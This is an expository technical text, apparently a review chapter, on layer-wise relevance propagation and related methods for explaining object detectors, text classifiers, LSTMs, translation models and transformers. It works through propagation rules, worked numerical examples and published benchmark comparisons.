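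In Kuroki and Yamasaki's formulas for contrastive LRP on YOLOv5, each output position has relevance only for its most probable class. Positions in the box where the target class is most probable start with positive relevance, and positions where another class is most probable start with negative relevance. If the target is "car", a person standing in front of the car could therefore produce negative relevance. But if "car" is the most probable class everywhere in the box, there is no negative relevance, and the map can't show why the detector chose "car" over "truck".

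### Coordinates have no natural zero

Unlike a class score, a coordinate does not get higher with more evidence, and it has no rival classes to compare it with. Suppose one default box lies 10 pixels to the left of a dog and another lies 10 pixels to the right. The first needs an offset of +10 and the second −10, although both boxes must be moved to the same dog. If a default box already fits perfectly, the offset is 0 and so is the total relevance, even though the network had to use the picture to predict that offset.

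Subtracting the correct position from the output doesn't solve the problem, because it only changes the output neuron's bias, and under LRP-0 every pixel keeps the same relevance.

Tsunakawa and colleagues choose the propagation rule by the sign of the offset. If the offset is positive, they follow only the contributions that raised it, and if it is negative, only those that lowered it. They then subtract the average relevance across all classes, which leaves the features that matter more for the box's position than for classification in general. They apply this to a box that SSD wrongly moved up and to the left and made wider and taller, and produce a separate map for each of the four offsets.

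Positive relevance then means support for the movement that actually took place. But when the movement is small, a slight change in the offset can reverse the explanation. If the dog's head contributes +5 to the vertical offset and its feet contribute −4.9, the offset is 0.1. Before the class average is subtracted, all the relevance goes to the head. If the feet contributed −5.1 instead, the offset would be −0.1 and all the relevance would go to the feet.

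Masking methods avoid the problem by explaining how well two boxes match. They hide parts of the image, run the detector again and compare the new boxes with a target box. A common measure is intersection over union, the area that both boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 0 when the boxes don't overlap and 1 when they are identical.

Kuroki and Yamasaki used such a score to study a detection error in which the box around a cat wrongly included its reflection in a nearby car. They took the correct box as the target and found the regions that lowered the predicted box's match with it. When they covered a few pixels in those regions, the detector drew an accurate box. This is only one image, but the edit tests the explanation directly, and a user could do the same with a coordinate map from LRP.

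### Measuring reliance on the background

An ordinary relevance map for a segmentation network often looks much like the predicted outline, because it adds up the explanations of all the pixels inside the outline, and the prediction for each pixel depends heavily on its surroundings. Dreyer and colleagues therefore developed L-CRP, which extends concept relevance propagation to detection and segmentation. It draws a separate map for each internal channel. For a bus, the two most relevant channels responded to wheels and to the yellow and black of American school buses, while the ordinary map covered the whole vehicle.

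Dreyer and colleagues tested LRP on two segmentation networks, UNet and DeepLabV3+, and two detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6. In one test, they switched off the most relevant channels one after another for 100 predictions and measured the change in the score. Relevance identified influential channels better than activation did. On YOLOv5, for example, LRP-epsilon scored 2.39, LRP-gamma 2.02 and LRP with α = 1, β = 0 1.85, compared with 1.46 for the channels' highest activation. However, the plain gradient did best on DeepLabV3+. Dreyer and colleagues recommend LRP-gamma as a compromise because LRP-epsilon gave noisier results.

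The channel maps also make it possible to measure reliance on the background. The context score of a channel is

C = (positive relevance outside the object) / (all positive relevance)

averaged over many detections of one class. A channel with 3 units of positive relevance inside the object and 1 outside has a score of 0.25. For segmentation, the researchers used exact outlines, but for detection they had only boxes. Background in the corners of a box therefore counts as part of the object, and the score underestimates reliance on context.

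The same channel can have very different scores for different classes, so the score has to be calculated separately for each class. One channel in YOLOv6 responded to a wavy texture in the blankets on beds, the feathers of birds and the water around boats.

To check the context scores, Dreyer and colleagues altered the backgrounds of 60 detections in eight ways and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. The correlation between these changes and the context scores ranged from 0.55 on UNet to 0.80 on YOLOv5. The typical gap between the two measures was 0.17, compared with 0.40 when the context scores were calculated from activations. Activations exaggerated the role of the background because a channel for giraffe skin, for example, is active on every giraffe in the picture. But both measures use LRP, so the check is stronger evidence that the relevance values are consistent with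 each other than that they are right about the model.

The edits are better evidence. YOLOv6 appeared to use dog features to detect frisbees, and when the researchers painted a dog out of one image, the model no longer detected the frisbee. Switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in images with a dog and had no significant effect in images without one. The lack of effect without a dog suggests that the channels were not simply part of how the model recognises frisbees. The average effect is small, though, so the missed frisbee shouldn't be taken as typical.

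In a similar test on surfboards and people, switching off "person" channels hurt the detection of surfboards more than switching off "surfboard" channels hurt the detection of people. In four of the published examples, switching off three of the layer's 512 channels made YOLOv6 miss the surfboard. The likely reason for the difference is that 97% of the training images with a surfboard also contain a person, while only 5% of those with a person contain a surfboard. The model may therefore miss drifting boards with nobody on them, even if it scores well on an ordinary test set.

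### Comparison with Grad-CAM and masking

Published uses of LRP on YOLO include *Object detection characteristics in a learning factory environment using YOLOv8* (2025), which applies it to a detector in a factory built for teaching. Numerical comparisons with other methods are harder to find. Kuroki and Yamasaki compare them on YOLOv5s, the small version of YOLOv5, using a random tenth of the validation images from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and from PASCAL VOC. The table gives the COCO results.

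| Method | Share inside the box (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive LRP | 0.166 | 0.177 | 0.461 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.215 | 0.142 | 0.496 |
| D-RISE | 0.205 | 0.035 | 0.636 |
| BSED | 0.244 | 0.034 | 0.667 |

*Black Box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduces D-RISE, which covers random parts of the image and gives more weight to parts that preserve the detection when left visible. BSED, Kuroki and Yamasaki's own method, approximates Shapley values by covering different proportions of the image. Deletion and insertion are perturbation tests that remove pixels from the image, or add them to a black one, in order of importance.

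LRP did worse than Grad-CAM on all three measures, and both did much worse than the masking methods on deletion. The results on PASCAL VOC show the same pattern. But the comparison favours masking, because the tests use the score that D-RISE and BSED explain, which combines class and box overlap. Contrastive LRP started from class probabilities at many positions, so the test partly penalizes it for explaining a different score.

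The figure for the share inside the box has another flaw because Kuroki and Yamasaki rescaled each map to deal with negative values. The lowest value became 0 and the highest became 1, so in a map from −1 to 1, a pixel with no relevance counts as 0.5. Suppose a box covers a fifth of the image and has an average relevance of 0.5, while every pixel outside has none. After rescaling, the averages are 0.75 inside and 0.5 outside, and the box's share is only 27%. Rescaling doesn't affect the deletion and insertion figures, which depend only on the order of the pixels.

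Perturbation tests on detectors, unlike those on classifiers, also require choosing which box to score after the image is altered. Dreyer and colleagues follow the score of one particular box, whereas Kuroki and Yamasaki look for the best match among all the boxes the detector returns. If the detector now assigns the object to a neighbouring box, the score drops in the first test but may barely change in the second, so researchers should report which test they used.

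LRP is clearly faster than masking. Dreyer and colleagues report that their method takes seconds per explanation, while masking takes minutes. Kuroki and Yamasaki measured 47 seconds for D-RISE and 174 seconds for BSED on one GPU, and Kirchknopf and colleagues needed about half a second for Grad-CAM. These times come from different models and machines, but those differences alone can't explain such a large gap.

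Masking can require far fewer model runs if the goal is only to find a region that is enough for detection. In *You Only Explain Once*, Kelly, Chockler and colleagues (2023) mask parts of all the detected boxes at the same time and repeatedly narrow down the regions that still produce the detections. For images with ten objects, their method ran YOLO 271 times on average, compared with 2,071 for a version that handles objects separately. With 20 objects, the figures were 321 and 3,864. The resulting region isn't always what a person would choose (for one detected person, it was a foot), and the method only looks inside each box, so it could not have discovered that a frisbee detection depended on a dog.

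Grad-CAM is fast too, but in its original form it responds to every object of the same class. *Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++* modifies it to produce a map for a single object. Kirchknopf and colleagues also warn about scaling each map separately. On one street scene, their detector mistook a red poster with white text for a truck, and the map looked as strong as one for a confident detection. Scaling all the maps in the dataset together revealed that the activations were weak. LRP maps need to be scaled together for the same reason.

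Newer methods try to cover both class and position. Hogan (2025), in *DetDSHAP*, adapts DeepSHAP, a faster relative of SHAP for neural networks, to explain individual YOLOv5 boxes. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, use Shapley values to explain both the class and the box, including the joint effects of pixels that matter only in combination. They report more accurate maps than earlier methods. All the LRP studies above used convolutional networks, and their results may not carry over to transformer-based detectors, whose attention layers need different propagation rules.

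For convolutional detectors, LRP takes less compute than masking or editing the image. This suggests using LRP to screen many detections for suspicious channels or backgrounds, then using masking or editing on the few that matter.

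## Explaining text classifiers, recurrent networks and translation

A text classifier has one logit per topic or sentiment, so the explained score is the same kind of number as for a photograph. The input needs an extra step, because a network can't multiply a word by a weight. It first replaces each word with a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers learned from a large body of text, in which words with similar meanings have similar numbers. LRP ends at these numbers, and the user adds up their relevance to get one signed value per word:

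Rₜ = Σᵢ Rᵢₜ

Here Rᵢₜ is the relevance of component i of the word at position t. A word whose three components have relevances of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 has a relevance of 0.4. Summing preserves the total relevance, but relevances with opposite signs can cancel.

Most of the studies below date from 2016 to 2023 and examined networks that are small by today's standards. Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in most language work.

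### Equal accuracy, different words

In *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) compared two classifiers on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from twenty internet discussion groups on subjects such as medicine, space and computer graphics. They trained the classifiers on 11,314 posts and tested them on 7,532 from a different period.

One classifier was a convolutional network with 800 filters, each covering two neighbouring words. For each filter, a max-pooling layer keeps only the highest value in the post, and the topic scores are weighted sums of these values. Most words therefore get little or no relevance. The other classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which ignores word order. Its input is each word's count in the post, scaled up for words that few posts contain (TF-IDF weighting). The SVM's score is a sum over words, so the relevance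 of a word is its weight times its input, plus an equal share of the bias.

The network classified 80.19% of the test posts correctly and the SVM 80.10%. To see which words each model relied on, the team computed relevance for one topic over all test posts and listed the words with the highest values. For space, the network's list began with "spacecraft", "orbit" and "NASA". Some words on its lists never appeared in the training posts, but their vectors resembled those of words that did. The SVM's twenty most relevant words for space included "pat", "henry" and "nicho". Of the 201 occurrences of "henry" in the training posts, 79.1% were in the space group, and "nicho" appeared in nine training posts, all of them about space. These were presumably the names of people who often wrote to the group.

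Arras and colleagues conclude that the network is more explainable than the SVM. But the SVM is linear, so its relevance values show exactly how it reached its score, apart from the bias. The SVM therefore does rely on the names, which is a flaw in what it learned. This shortcut works as long as the same people keep writing about space. Test accuracy didn't reveal the problem because the test posts came from the same groups.

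Some of the SVM's other odd values may come from the bias. In one post, words such as "sickness" and "distress" received negative relevance for medicine. If the bias is negative, a word's share of it can outweigh that word's small positive contribution, so the word seems to count against the topic.

The team tested the convolutional networks on 4,963 posts of at least 100 words, deleting up to 50 words per post by setting their vectors to zero. In correctly classified posts, deleting the most relevant words first lowered accuracy faster than deleting words by sensitivity or at random. In misclassified posts, deleting the words with the most negative relevance for the true topic raised accuracy the most. Sensitivity analysis did worse than random there, because squared gradients have no sign and their lowest values mark words that hardly matter. The team reported these results only as curves.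 Networks with filters of two or three words also lost accuracy faster than one with single-word filters, which is weak evidence that they used word combinations.

Since deletion affects the two kinds of classifier differently, the team compared them in another way. They condensed each post into one vector, in which relevance decides how much each word counts:

dᵢ = Σₜ Rᵢₜ · xᵢₜ

where xᵢₜ is component i of the word at position t. For the SVM, the vector simply lists the relevance of each vocabulary word. They then assigned each post the most common topic among the posts with the most similar vectors. The table gives the percentage of correct topics.

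| What decides a word's weight | Word vectors (network) | Word counts (SVM) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP relevance | 80.8 | 79.8 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 79.9 | 78.4 |
| Rarity of the word (TF-IDF) | 68.2 | 75.9 |
| Nothing, all words count equally | 62.1 | 66.7 |

The large gain over equal weights is less impressive than it looks, because the relevance explains the topic that the classifier predicted. The vectors therefore already contain the classifier's answer, and 80.8% is close to the network's own accuracy. The result shows that relevance picks out words that go with that answer, but it is poor evidence that either the network or the SVM is more explainable. The gap between the network's 80.8% and the SVM's 79.8% was significant only at the 10% level, and the network's figure fell to 78.5%, below the SVM's, when each word had one relevance value instead of one per component.

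### Gates in recurrent networks

Before transformers, the standard network for text was the long short-term memory network (LSTM). It reads one word at a time and updates a memory:

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · zₜ

Here cₜ is the memory after word t, and zₜ is a new signal computed from that word and the network's previous output. The input gate iₜ and the forget gate fₜ are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the new signal enters and how much of the old memory stays. A third gate controls what the memory outputs. LRP has a natural way to divide a sum but not a product. If a signal of 0.8 passes a gate of 0.5, the result is 0.4, and there is no obvious way to divide it between the signal and the gate.

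When an LSTM multiplies a signal by a gate, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, give all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They argue that the gate already affects how much relevance the product receives, because a nearly closed gate makes the product small, and a small product receives little relevance from the layer above. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, derive the same rule from deep Taylor decomposition. The nearest reference point at which the product is zero has the same gate value and a signal of zero, so only the signal differs. The derivation is exact only if the signal does not pass through a saturating function such as tanh, which standard LSTMs use.

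Other researchers divided the relevance between the gate and the signal, either in proportion to their values or equally. Proportional division is unstable when the signal is negative, because the two values can nearly cancel. For example, a gate of 0.5 and a signal of −0.4 have a product of −0.2 and a sum of 0.1. If the product's relevance is also −0.2, the gate receives 0.5/0.1 times that relevance, or −1, and the signal receives +0.8. Using absolute values instead gives −0.11 to the gate and −0.09 to the signal, and equal division gives −0.1 to each.

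The forget gates also determine how far back relevance reaches, since an earlier word's contribution passes through every later forget gate. If these gates are all 0.9, a contribution from 20 steps back shrinks to 12% of its original size, and so does its relevance. Low relevance at the start of a long text may therefore accurately reflect how little of it the network retains.

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) tested the rules on arithmetic, where the right explanation is known. Each input was a sequence of random numbers, two of which appeared in a separate channel. The team trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single memory cell, to add those two numbers and another 50 to subtract the second from the first. For subtraction, the relevance in a good explanation should have a correlation of 1 with the first number and −1 with the second, and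 all other numbers should receive no relevance.

They then studied an LSTM that sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. It was right on 46.3% of the test sentences, or 82.9% when it only had to tell positive from negative. They removed up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences. In correctly classified sentences they started with the words that most supported the true class, and in misclassified ones with the words that most opposed it. In the last two columns of the table, 0 is the effect of random deletion, and 100 is the effect of deleting words by their leave-one-out scores, measured in probabilities.

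| Method | Subtraction: correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Relevance on the two numbers | Deleting supporting words | Deleting opposing words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, all to the signal | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% | 97 | 49 |
| LRP, proportional | 0.03 | −0.08 | 15% | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute values | 0.01 | −0.23 | 15% | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, equal shares | 0.08 | −0.29 | 42% | −3 | 3 |
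| Gradient times input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% | 66 | 31 |
| Leave-one-out (raw scores) | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49% | 92 | 36 |

Contextual decomposition, a method made for LSTMs, splits the network's memory into a part due to a chosen word or phrase and a part due to everything else. Both it and leave-one-out scores passed the addition test but failed on subtraction, where, unlike in addition, the network must store which number came first. Arras and colleagues suggest that leave-one-out scores failed because the networks had not been trained on sequences with only one of the two numbers.

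The sentiment test is less independent than the arithmetic test because its upper reference point is a leave-one-out score, which favors methods that agree with such scores. On supporting words, LRP gives nearly the same result as leave-one-out with one backward pass instead of one run of the network per word. The gap between LRP and gradient times input shows that the two are not equivalent in an LSTM, although LRP-0 and gradient times input are equivalent in a plain ReLU network.

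Poerner, Schütze and Roth used the same gate rule in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018). One of their tasks was to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, which should depend on the verb's subject. According to Arras and colleagues, LRP and DeepLIFT performed best on this task, both with all relevance assigned to the signal.

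The rule that assigns all relevance to the signal and none to the gate fails when a word acts mainly by opening a gate. Arras and colleagues built a small game in which coins count only after the player has picked up a moneybag, and they trained a simplified LSTM to predict the final reward. The network used its input gate to start counting coins once the player had the bag. Under the signal rule, the coins received relevance and the moneybag received none, although no coin would have counted without it. Dividing relevance between gate and signal, either proportionally or equally, did assign relevance to the bag. The signal rule also did worse at arithmetic when the LSTM had more memory cells, perhaps because the gates then stored some of the numbers. A user who suspects that a word mainly opens a gate should compare two gate rules, or delete the word.

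### A sentence with a negation

Negation is a good test of signed relevance because it changes the meaning of other words. The sentiment LSTM wrongly classified the sentence "it never fails to engage us" as negative. The relevance map locates the error by showing "fails" as strong evidence for the negative class and "never" as having almost no effect. When Arras and colleagues tested shorter sentences, the network correctly classified "never engages us" as negative, so it could handle "never" in principle. They suggest that the strong sentiment of "fails" outweighed the effect of "never" in the original sentence.

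The network did better with simple negations. Over 213 phrases like "not good" that it classified as negative, the negation had an average relevance of 2.5 for the negative class, and the positive word had an average of −1.4. In "very good", both words had positive relevance for the very positive class, with 1.1 for "very" and 4.5 for "good". The values depend on context. In the 2017 examples by Arras and colleagues, "not" had positive relevance for "very negative" when it came before "good" and negative relevance when it came before "horrible".

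However, a single map can't express that "not" reverses the word after it. Suppose a model gives "engages us" a score of +1, "never engages us" −1, "fails to engage us" −1 and "never fails to engage us" +1. "Never" and "fails" each lower the score by 2 when used alone, so adding their effects predicts 1 − 2 − 2 = −3 for the full phrase instead of +1. Shapley values average each word's effect with and without the other word. Adding "never" changes the score by −2 without "fails" and by +2 with it, so its average is 0, and the same holds for "fails". In a map of these values, two words that cancel each other would look the same as two words that the model ignored.

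Contextual decomposition suits this problem better because it can score "never fails" as a unit, but its failure at subtraction is a reason for caution. The simplest check is to run the model on the shorter versions of the sentence, as Arras and colleagues did.

### What a translation owes to its source

A translation system generates one word at a time, using the source sentence and the prefix, which is the words it has already generated. If it relies too much on the prefix, it may produce fluent text that has little to do with the source, which researchers call a hallucination.

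Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, used LRP to measure this balance in a transformer that translated English into French. For each new word, they started from the logit of the most likely word and divided it among the source words and the prefix. They set the total to 1, so that

R(source) + R(prefix) = 1

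Conservation makes this possible, since importance scores from other methods have no fixed total to take a share of. The shares also have to be positive. If the source had a relevance of 3 and the prefix −2, they would add up to 1, but "300% from the source" would mean little. The researchers therefore used α = 1 and β = 0 (with separate rules for attention layers), which discards negative contributions. They had also tried giving negative contributions equal weight but rejected this after looking at the maps, which is a weak reason. A source share of 0.7 thus means that 70% of the positive contributions lead back to the source, not that the score would fall by 70% without it.

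Averaged over 1,000 sentences, the source share fell as the translation progressed and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence marker. As training data grew from 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs, models generally relied more on the source and concentrated on fewer source words. During training, the source share first fell and then rose. *An Empirical study of Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2023) applies a similar analysis to systems that learn without translated sentence pairs.

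To imitate a hallucination, Voita and colleagues replaced the prefix with part of an unrelated French sentence. The source share dropped at every position, even when the false prefix was a single word. They linked this to standard training, in which the prefix is always correct, so the model never has to recover from its own mistakes. Minimum risk training, which scores whole translations produced by the model, led to the highest source share under random prefixes. Earlier work had found that it also reduces hallucinations. These results fit the idea that a low source share signals invented output, although the researchers, rather than the model, supplied the false prefixes.

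*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) introduced ALTI+, a later method that doesn't use LRP. It tracks how much of each word's vector remains from layer to layer. Measured with ALTI+, the source share also fell in hallucinations that the researchers induced by inserting a meaningless token into the prefix.

LRP gave a different result for hallucinations triggered by a damaged source sentence. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) misspelled words, capitalised them or inserted an extra token in English sentences, and collected 2,200 cases in which the Chinese translation became completely different. In one case, removing a few letters from a sentence about Republicans abroad produced a translation about administrators' right to delete comments. The team used the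 same propagation rules as Voita and colleagues but found that the source share was slightly higher (by about 0.1) in the hallucinations than in the good translations.

In the hallucinations, relevance was concentrated on a few source words, which stayed nearly the same from one output word to the next, whereas in a normal translation it moves through the source sentence. LRP showed both signs in repetitive and in fluent hallucinations, while attention weights gave opposite results for the two types. A detector built on these patterns also worked on hallucinations from unaltered sentences, where it outperformed detectors that used translation-quality estimates or large pretrained models.

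In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) tested the source share on unaltered sentences too. They measured it with ALTI+ because LRP takes more computation. They used 3,415 suspicious German-to-English translations, of which human annotators had marked 323 as hallucinations, and compared the source share with the translation's average log-probability, a simple measure of the model's confidence. When each detector was set to catch 90% of the translations that had nothing to do with the source, 67.4% of the source-share detector's alarms were correct, against 31.0% for log-probability. For all hallucinations, including partial ones, the figures were 12.5% and 13.9%. The source share is an average over all output words, so a translation that is only partly invented can still have a normal value.

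These percentages would be lower in everyday use, because the team chose the 3,415 translations from 1.8 million by looking for ones that seemed wrong. LaBSE, a separate model that compares the meaning of two sentences, did about as well as the source share on fully detached translations (70.3%) and better over all hallucinations (25.9%).

A second method also showed that a false prefix lowers the source share, and a low share helped detect one severe kind of natural hallucination. The link between hallucination and a low source share did not hold for the hallucinations that Xu and colleagues provoked. The studies differ in their languages, their attribution methods and how the hallucinations arose, so it isn't clear which difference matters. It makes sense to record both the source share and how much the source pattern changes when monitoring a system.

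Contributions can also reveal the opposite error, omission. *HalOmi* (2023), a benchmark of hallucinations and omissions in several languages, includes a variant of ALTI+ that measures how much the system used each source word over the whole translation. If many source words contributed little, the translation has probably omitted part of the sentence.

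## Propagating relevance through transformer models

Transformers need their own propagation rules because of their attention layers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector. In an attention layer, it multiplies this vector by learned weights to get three new ones, called the query, the key and the value. To update token j, it compares j's query with the key of every token i, which gives a match score zⱼᵢ. The softmax function turns the match scores into attention weights Aⱼᵢ, which are positive and sum to one. The output for token j is the average of all the values under these weights:

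zⱼᵢ = qⱼ · kᵢ / √d

Aⱼᵢ = exp(zⱼᵢ) / Σₘ exp(zⱼₘ)

oⱼ = Σᵢ Aⱼᵢ vᵢ

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors. Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel and passes the results to ordinary fully connected layers. Vision transformers work the same way, with small square patches of an image as tokens. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an early use of LRP on transformers, measured only the relevance of whole heads, so it did not propagate relevance all the way back to the input.

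### Why the ordinary rules fail

Attention raises the same problem as the gates of an LSTM because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the attention weights and the values. If a token has match scores of 1.1 and 0 with two tokens whose values are 4 and 8, the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 3 + 2 = 5. With equal match scores the output would have been 6, so the unequal weights lowered it.

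Gradient times input, which is equivalent to LRP-0 in a plain ReLU network, assigns relevances of 3 and 2 to the two values. It also assigns −0.825 each to the query and the first key, because raising their match score would shift attention towards the smaller value. The relevances sum to 3.35, while the output is 5. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) traces such gaps to the covariance between the match scores and the token vectors. The two are likely to vary together because the network computes the scores from the vectors.

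Layer normalization causes a larger loss of relevance. It subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides the result by their standard deviation. If all the activations grow by 10%, the output stays the same, so the gradient-times-input attributions below the layer add up to almost zero, however much relevance arrives from above. Ali and colleagues found that the sum of these attributions was almost anticorrelated with the model's output in a transformer that recognized handwritten digits.

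### Holding the attention weights fixed

Ali and colleagues' solution, now known as CP-LRP (for "conservative propagation"), treats the attention weights as constants while it computes the explanation. Attention then becomes a linear layer, and all the relevance goes to the values:

R(vᵢ) = Σⱼ (Aⱼᵢ vᵢ / oⱼ) · R(oⱼ)

The rule applies to each entry of the vectors separately. In the example, the two values receive relevance of 3 and 2, and the queries and keys receive none.

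CP-LRP also treats the standard deviation in layer normalization as a constant. For activations of 3 and 1, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the normalized values are 1 and −1. If the first normalized value receives all the relevance, CP-LRP assigns 1.5 to the first activation and −0.5 to the second, which add up to 1. Gradient times input assigns zero to both activations.

Instead of programming these rules, users can mark the attention weights and standard deviations as constants with PyTorch's `detach()` and then compute gradient times input.

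Ali and colleagues tested the two changes separately on nine datasets of text, digits and molecules. For text, they started with blank tokens, restored the real ones in order of relevance, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, gradient times input scored 0.847. Fixing only the attention weights raised this to 0.855, fixing only the standard deviations in normalization raised it to 0.907, and doing both gave 0.908. The combination scored best on all nine datasets, but most of the gain came from the normalization change. On the longer film reviews of IMDB, fixing only the attention weights did slightly worse than gradient times input (0.911 against 0.920).

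Ali and colleagues also used CP-LRP to look for bias in DistilBERT, a small public model that rates film reviews as positive or negative. They ranked the names in the reviews by their relevance to the difference between the two outputs. They found no consistent difference between female and male names. The names that contributed most to "positive" were common Western male ones such as "lee" and "barry", while "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein" were among those that contributed most to "negative". Ali and colleagues prefer this method to inserting names into template sentences, which may be unlike anything in the training data. But a name's relevance also depends on the sentence around it. Replacing "chan" with "lee" in the same review and comparing the scores would test the name's effect directly.

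CP-LRP's main weakness is that it can't explain how the attention weights arise. It follows the same principle as the signal rule for recurrent networks, which gave the moneybag in the coin game no relevance. Under CP-LRP, a token that mainly directs attention to other tokens likewise receives little or no relevance.

### Splitting relevance between weights and values

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, divide the relevance equally between the attention weights and the values. With p as the position of an entry within a vector, the rules are

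R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ (Aⱼᵢ vᵢₚ / 2oⱼₚ) · R(oⱼₚ)

R(vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ (Aⱼᵢ vᵢₚ / 2oⱼₚ) · R(oⱼₚ)

The weights' half then passes through the softmax to the match scores:

R(zⱼᵢ) = zⱼᵢ · (R(Aⱼᵢ) − Aⱼᵢ Σₘ R(Aⱼₘ))

AttnLRP divides the relevance of each match score equally between the query and the key. It handles layer normalization the same way as CP-LRP.

In the example, the two values receive relevance of 1.5 and 1, and so do the two attention weights. The softmax rule then gives the first match score 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5) = −0.41 and the second match score 0. The negative relevance makes sense because the high first score directed attention to the smaller value. But the weights received 2.5 in total and the match scores received −0.41, so 2.91 is missing.

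Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing relevance to a hidden bias in the softmax. When all match scores are zero, the softmax still returns equal weights rather than zeros, so part of its output doesn't come from the scores. They add that assigning all the relevance to the scores can make the calculation numerically unstable. Anyone checking conservation has to count the relevance assigned to this bias, as with the biases of ordinary neurons.

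Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on the language models Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5 and on vision transformers. They report that it was much more faithful than other methods, including gradient methods, attention maps and methods that repeatedly alter the input. They used LRP-gamma for the linear layers of vision transformers because these models gave noisy maps, while LRP-epsilon was sufficient for those of language models.

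AttnLRP also assigns relevance to internal neurons. For the prompt "Ice bears live in the", the researchers used it to find the neuron behind the answer "Arctic". Switching that neuron off and activating others changed the answer to "Desert" or "Candy Store". This is a single example, but it shows that the neurons affected the answer.

### Finding the subject of a verb

Poerner, Schütze and Roth used a grammar task on recurrent networks in which the model chooses the singular or plural form of a verb, and this task also works as a test for transformers. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 29,000 real sentences in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* and explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. The table gives the percentage of correctly predicted sentences in which at least one of the two most relevant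 tokens belonged to the subject.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 64.1 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| CP-LRP | 68.8 | 56.0 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| Size of the gradient | 77.5 | 55.5 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Gradient times input | 29.2 | 21.2 | 26.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
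| Random values | 8.0 | 8.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

ALTI-Logit is related to the ALTI+ method used on translation systems. It divides the logit among the outputs of the layers and traces the attention part back to the tokens, but not the fully connected part. It would need a major redesign to work on BERT.

The best method depends on the model family. Arras and colleagues can't explain why, since the three families have similar components. Two of these researchers also helped develop AttnLRP, which makes the third place they report for it on GPT-2 more credible.

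The maps were imprecise on the other measures. The best method for each model put only 22% to 41% of its positive relevance on the subject. A classifier that labelled tokens as part of the subject only if their relevance was positive did worse than chance with AttnLRP, CP-LRP and ALTI-Logit. Some of the relevance outside the subject may still be accurate. In "these keys", for example, the word "these" also shows that the verb should be plural, but the benchmark counts its relevance as an error.

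Labeling errors in a benchmark can matter as much as the choice of method. An earlier benchmark labeled the first subject in each sentence as the correct one, even when the verb belonged to a different subject. On GPT-2 small, correcting the labels raised ALTI-Logit's average score for how high it ranked the subject (1 is perfect) from about 0.60 to 0.81.

Voita and colleagues used attention rules to measure how much the source contributes to a translation. Arras and colleagues left these rules out because they can be unstable and conserve relevance only after an extra rescaling step. The source and prefix shares in Voita and colleagues' study therefore add up to one partly because of the rescaling.

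They also made AttnLRP faster with a variant of the `detach()` method. To divide relevance equally between a and b, the software replaces the product ab with ½ab + [½ab], where the term in square brackets is treated as a constant. The output is unchanged, but each factor has half its usual gradient, so gradient times input gives it half the relevance. This version ran 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the LXT library on BERT base and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on the smaller Llama model.

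### The order of multiplication

The equal split has a flaw when there are three or more factors, because the relevance each factor receives depends on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a program multiplies 2 by 3 first, AttnLRP's rule gives 12 to their product and 12 to the 4, then splits the first 12 equally between the 2 and the 3, so the result is (6, 6, 12). If the program multiplies 3 by 4 first, the result is (12, 6, 6).

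The two programs compute the same function, so the rule violates implementation invariance, the requirement that an explanation depend only on the function a model computes. Leave-one-out scores meet this requirement. Setting any factor to zero reduces the output from 24 to 0, so each factor scores 24. These scores add up to 72, so no method that conserves the output could match them, but a rule that treated the three factors together could give each factor 8.

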